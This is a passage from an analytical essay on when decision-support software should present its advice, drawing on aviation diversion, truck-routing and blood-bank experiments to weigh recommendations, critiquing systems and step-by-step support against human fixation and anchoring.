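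They expected the first two designs to keep pilots involved, because a pilot would have to look at the data to choose a route. But they warned that people may fixate on the options shown. A pilot could then miss a better route that the computer had not found, or fail to notice that one of its routes was poor.

Their own Case 3, the flight through the Texas storms, is a useful test of these proposals on paper:

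- **The best route of each class** would have shown pilots an eastern and a western route. But most pilots in the automatic group had already looked at more than one direction, and a second computed route would not have corrected the uneven way in which several of them compared the two.
- **Hiding unsuitable segments** might have made things worse. A pilot who hid everything with more than light turbulence could have lost the end of the western route, while the gap between the two severe storms stayed on the map.
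- **A warning near developing storms** addresses the actual danger, because the eastern route passed extremely close to a forecast cell. It would work only if the designers chose a suitable distance and the software recognised that the storms might grow.

The warning therefore looks like the best of the three for this case, but it does the least to involve the pilot in planning. So involving the pilot and protecting against a particular error are partly separate goals.

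The diversion experiment in *Beyond Recommendations* provides evidence of fixation. The recommendation tool marked up to three airports for pilots to choose from. When Hamburg closed, these included Düsseldorf and Hanover, which was the poor choice. The tool left out Berlin because the weather there was slightly worse, although pilots the researchers had consulted beforehand considered Berlin a valid choice.

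Seven of the eight pilots who had the plain table of airports chose Berlin, compared with none of the eight who had recommendations. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a split this extreme about 0.1% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The Berlin result is stronger evidence of an effect than the difference in how many pilots chose Hanover, but this comparison was chosen after seeing the results. The experiment can't show which feature led pilots to avoid Berlin, because the tool also sorted the table by its own ranking and coloured Berlin's slightly wet runway red.

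A short list could include a blank space for the person to fill in before choosing. One pilot in the experiment suggested something similar, a blank column in the table for factors the software did not cover. Writing "traffic" at the top of that column might well have led a pilot to reconsider Hanover, but the pilot would first have had to think of traffic.

### Why correcting a finished plan is difficult

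In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) tested whether people correct the errors in a computed plan when they are told it could be wrong and asked to fix it. The 247 participants, recruited online, assigned trucks to delivery regions to earn as much revenue as possible. On each of four maps, they first saw a plan from a different simulated "bot", then revised it. The bots' plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total, and the researchers designed the errors so that a careful novice could find them.

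Participants trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one, but they still performed significantly worse with each of the three flawed bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues think participants may have anchored on the wrong plan, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little.

The experiment included wrong advice, but it can't establish anchoring because nobody made a plan from scratch. A perfect plan needs no work, so participants could have done worse with the poor plans simply because those left them most of the task. To show that poor plans did harm, the experiment would have needed to find that people given them did worse than people who started with an empty map.

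Checking the plans still seems to have achieved little. If each level of accuracy appeared equally often, someone who accepted every plan unchanged would have scored 70% on average. Participants averaged between 72.5% and 76.9% on the four maps, so if both figures use the same scale, their revisions gained them only about 3 to 7 percentage points.

People who said they were familiar with route planning trusted the bots more and did somewhat worse. They were online workers rating their own familiarity, so this is weak evidence about professional dispatchers. The bot's accuracy explained 3% to 4% of the variation in people's scores on the first two maps and 1% or less on the last two. This effect was small throughout, and it may have shrunk because participants learned to rely on the bots less.

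### Planning first and then receiving a critique

A critiquing system reverses the order by having the person work first. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (2009) describes a user who proposes a decision and a system that reviews it against the known circumstances. The system may then point out risks, suggest improvements, or list alternatives with their merits.

Such a system can be useful even if it cannot solve the whole problem. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, notes that it can operate with limited knowledge, which suits open-ended work. For example, a program that has only the crosswind limit for each airport could not plan a diversion, but it could have warned the co-pilot heading for Lisbon in the European simulator tests that the wind there was too strong.

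The best-known experiments on critiquing come from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to find out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because some would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose surface markers, or antigens, are known. If a sample that carries a certain antigen does not react, the patient probably lacks the matching antibody, so the technologist can rule it out and continue until few candidates remain. The rule is usually reliable, but a weak antibody may fail to react, and the rule would then eliminate the right answer.

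Guerlain, Smith and their co-workers found that an expert system that did part of this analysis for technologists led them to make new errors in cases beyond its competence, while a version that critiqued the technologists' own work did not. A plausible reason is that when software rules out antibodies, technologists see a shorter list and may never think about the antibody that is missing from it. Technologists who rule out antibodies themselves have looked at each reaction and may notice that one is unusually weak.

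In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had the critiquing system with a group who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critiques misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

The p-value does not measure the size of the improvement, and total errors across several cases can fall even when errors rise in one of them. As an invented example, suppose 100 technologists in each group solve four cases, and 40 of those without help get each case wrong, making 160 errors. If critiques cut the errors to 5 in each of three ordinary cases but raised them to 60 in the fourth, the total would still fall to 75. The finding of no new errors in difficult cases is therefore more important for judging brittleness than the overall error rate. The 1995 study compared technologists who received critiques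 with technologists who received no help, so it shows that critiques are better than nothing but not that they are better than recommendations.

### How a critiquing system can fail

A critiquing system can also fail outside the cases it was designed for, either by missing an error or by raising a false alarm about good work. In the blood bank, a system that relied on the ordinary rule would not comment if a technologist wrongly ruled out a weak antibody. If the technologist rightly kept that antibody on the list, the system might prompt them to remove it.

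Both failures could have happened at once in the Texas storms. If the testbed had critiqued pilots' routes using the same model that generated its suggestions, it would have raised no warning about the eastern route and would have flagged the better western one for its rain and turbulence.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let $u$ be the chance that a person's own plan is bad. The system flags a bad plan with probability $d$, and the person then repairs it with probability $r$. It flags a good plan with probability $f$, and the person then abandons it for a bad one with probability $s$. The chance of ending up with a bad plan is

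$$P = u\,(1 - d\,r) + (1-u)\,f\,s$$

In a routine case such as Case 2, where four of the ten sketchers took the slower southern detour, $u$ is 0.4. If the system flagged 90% of those plans because of the headwind, and pilots corrected 90% of the flagged plans, about 8% of pilots would still take the detour. This estimate leaves out the effect of false alarms. A critique could therefore recover most of the benefit of a computed route in ordinary cases.

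When the software misses every error, $d$ is zero and the formula becomes $u + (1-u)\,f\,s$. The person then does no better than someone planning alone, and does worse only by giving in to false alarms. In Case 3, one sketcher in ten chose the poor route, so $u$ is 0.1. If the software flagged every good route, the share choosing the poor route would be $0.1 + 0.9\,s$. This reaches 40%, the share in the automatic group, when a third of the pilots with good plans give in. Critiquing would therefore be safer than an early suggestion in that case if pilots overruled false alarms more than two times out of three.

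Whether they would overrule it depends partly on how often it has been right before. Consider a system that catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, when 5% of plans are bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bad plans | 40 | 10 |
| 950 good plans | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are justified, so busy dispatchers might start dismissing them. Only about 1% of unflagged plans are bad, so the absence of a flag is reassuring. But if the system can't detect the problem in a brittle case, the dispatcher can't infer anything about that plan from the absence of a flag. At the sketchers' error rate, one in ten unflagged plans would be bad, and the dispatcher would see the same screen as on an ordinary day.

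People treat the absence of a warning as approval. In *Beyond Recommendations*, some pilots who had already chosen an airport felt their choice was confirmed because the table showed no coloured warnings for it. Wrong advice can also mislead people who decide first, as it did pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

### Help with each step before a recommendation

A critique comes after the plan is made, so the person has no help while making it. The fourth design, step-by-step help, supports the person earlier without giving an answer. Many airlines teach a decision method called FOR-DEC, in which pilots establish the facts, list the options, weigh the risks and benefits, pause to think, decide, carry it out and check the result. A recommendation at the start offers a decision before the pilot has done the first three steps, while step-by-step help supports the pilot in doing them.

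*Beyond Recommendations* describes two medical examples in which software directs doctors' attention but leaves the diagnosis to them. One system guides pathologists to areas of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without showing how it has classified them. Its designers set it to include doubtful areas, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in those areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. The other example is a proposed redesign of a tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It would suggest laboratory tests that reduce the doctor's uncertainty instead of only giving a risk score.

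The researchers built what they call continuous support for pilots. During normal flight, a tablet lists the surrounding airports and colours possible problems, such as a wet runway, yellow or red. If something goes wrong, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the colours adjust. For example, a crosswind of 16 knots might not matter normally but could be critical after an engine failure. The list stays in order of flying time unless the pilot sorts it differently, and the software never recommends an airport.

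The experiment compared this with three other versions of the tool. One gave recommendations only after the emergency began. Another gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The last provided only a plain table during the emergency, without colours or recommendations. A hand-tuned scoring formula produced the recommendations.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
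|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

The researchers compared each version with the plain table, and only the version with recommendations alone was significantly worse. That does not show that continuous support is better than recommendations, since directly comparing six of eight pilots with four of eight gives p = 0.61, and six of eight with three of eight gives p = 0.31 (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The order of the results fits the theory that early recommendations narrow people's thinking, but groups of eight are too small to confirm it.

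Continuous support also introduced a bias. Berlin was the better option, but the software coloured its runway red because braking there was "medium to good". Pilots with the plain table noted the braking only briefly, if at all. Many of those who saw the red found it hard to ignore, although they too thought the runway was fine. One said that red "doesn't look so good" and that this had drawn attention to Hanover. A colour that marks one option as worse can therefore work like a recommendation.

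The support worked best when the emergency resembled what pilots had prepared for. In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had already made for an urgent landing. Six of the eight with the combined version had an airport in mind and took the recommendation as confirmation. In the first scenario, pilots had to deal with a failed engine for several minutes before choosing an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved and their plans were out of date. The closure of Hamburg was not urgent, so their plans for a quick landing did not apply. People's own plans can therefore also fail, because people prepare for particular kinds of event.

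Only the Hamburg scenario tested advice that left out an important fact. The researchers meant the heart attack scenario to test advice that pilots would dislike. The tool recommended Casablanca, but four pilots consulted beforehand had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. In the experiment, however, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, which they thought mattered more than staying in Europe.

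### Updating an answer is different from supporting a decision

Software that runs continuously can still present its answer before the person has worked one out. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for control towers at single-runway airports. It calculates the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and puts a number on the electronic strip that represents each aircraft. If an arriving aircraft speeds up, the assistant changes the order at once, and the controller can ask for an explanation.

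Controllers see this order without having to work one out first, so the tool is more like the testbed's automatic suggestion than like continuous support. In an early trial, some participants missed the arrows that marked a change of order. A controller who had been working out the order might have expected the change and looked for it.

Kirwan and colleagues reviewed the design with users and developers, going through possible failures step by step. They found that aircraft from a flying school could appear without notice and that the assistant would not automatically include them in its order. The controller would have to create a strip by hand and fit the aircraft into the order. The team responded with a function that would reorganise the strips even when a controller had added one manually.

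The review was a good way to find a brittle case before the tool entered service. It did not test the timing of advice or measure whether controllers would follow an order that left out an aircraft. The proposed function would also help only after someone had created the strip. Until then, the controller has to notice the aircraft on the radar or through the window, which is easier for someone who is still planning the traffic.

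### What involvement costs

Making people plan for themselves takes time, but giving them recommendations does not always make them faster. In the engine-failure scenario of *Beyond Recommendations*, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. Pilots with continuous support were 99 seconds faster than the plain-table group, and those with both aids were 119 seconds faster. The differences between the three aided groups could easily be due to chance. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with the plain table were about as fast as those with recommendations or continuous support alone, because they only needed to check the nearest airport. There were no clear differences in decision time in the Hamburg closure scenario.

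Recommendations probably saved less time than expected because pilots had to verify them. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The faster group had already considered Casablanca, so they had little to check when it was recommended.

These times leave out some of the attention that continuous support requires, because the clock started only when the pilot called up the tool or switched it to emergency mode, and pilots had been watching the table before then. The pilots also knew that an emergency was coming within minutes. On a real flight almost nothing happens for hours, and the typical participant had made only one or two diversions in an entire career. A pilot who has watched the colours change on 200 uneventful flights may stop looking at them,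 even though the tool supports pilots' existing habit of keeping a backup airport in mind during the cruise. A long trial on ordinary flights would show whether pilots keep preparing this way.

The experiment did not measure workload either, but the interviews give some indication of it. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was that it gathered a lot of information in one place, which even the plain table did. Some airlines have pilots fill in much the same table by hand. One pilot said the full method could take hours when "you only have fuel for half an hour". So much of the work that software can take over is collecting facts, which it can do without recommending anything.

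Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the coloured hints, although seven insisted that the hints had to make sense. More than half asked what the figures included, for example whether the time to an airport covered the approach. Such questions are useful because they bring pilots close to asking what the figures leave out.

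When people plan entirely alone, their routes also use more fuel and time in routine cases, as the sketchers' slower detours in Case 2 showed. An airline would bear that loss often and avoid a bad route only occasionally. A critique or a second computed route could recover much of the loss, but each adds a step, and the extra time accumulates when one dispatcher has to divert many flights in a row.

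*Beyond Recommendations* cites reviews of other work which found that people rely on advice more appropriately when they see it only after deciding, but like the software less. If an airline introduced this approach, dispatchers could enter a token plan just to see the computer's answer, completing the extra step without the thinking it was meant to encourage.

A captain in the diversion experiment said that captains should not name their preferred airport before the first officer has spoken, because the first officer would probably just agree. Several pilots wanted software to hold back its recommendation for the same reason. In a normal two-pilot cockpit, one pilot could make a plan from the facts while the other examined the computer's recommendation, and they could then compare the two. Layton and colleagues had a similar idea, in which the crew would review routes proposed by the dispatcher,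 or the dispatcher would review routes proposed by the crew. The experiment could not test either arrangement because it put one pilot at a time in the simulator.

An airline might also ask people to plan first only when a case looks difficult and show a recommendation immediately otherwise, which would keep most of the savings. But if software decides which cases are difficult, it will tend to overlook the ones it handles badly, as when the route-finder treated the route between the two Texas storms as safe. People could choose the cases instead, but they would need to spot the difficulty before looking at the recommendation.

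A safer addition would be to withhold the recommendation on a random share of suitable flights, perhaps one in ten. Dispatchers would keep practising, and the airline could compare the plans they made alone with those they made after seeing the recommendation. If the recommendation saved an average of 1.2% of a flight's fuel, as in Case 2, withholding it on 100 of 1,000 replanned flights would increase total fuel use by about as much as 1.2 flights burn. The airline should still provide the recommendation at once when time is short, as after an engine failure, so the comparison would cover only less urgent decisions.
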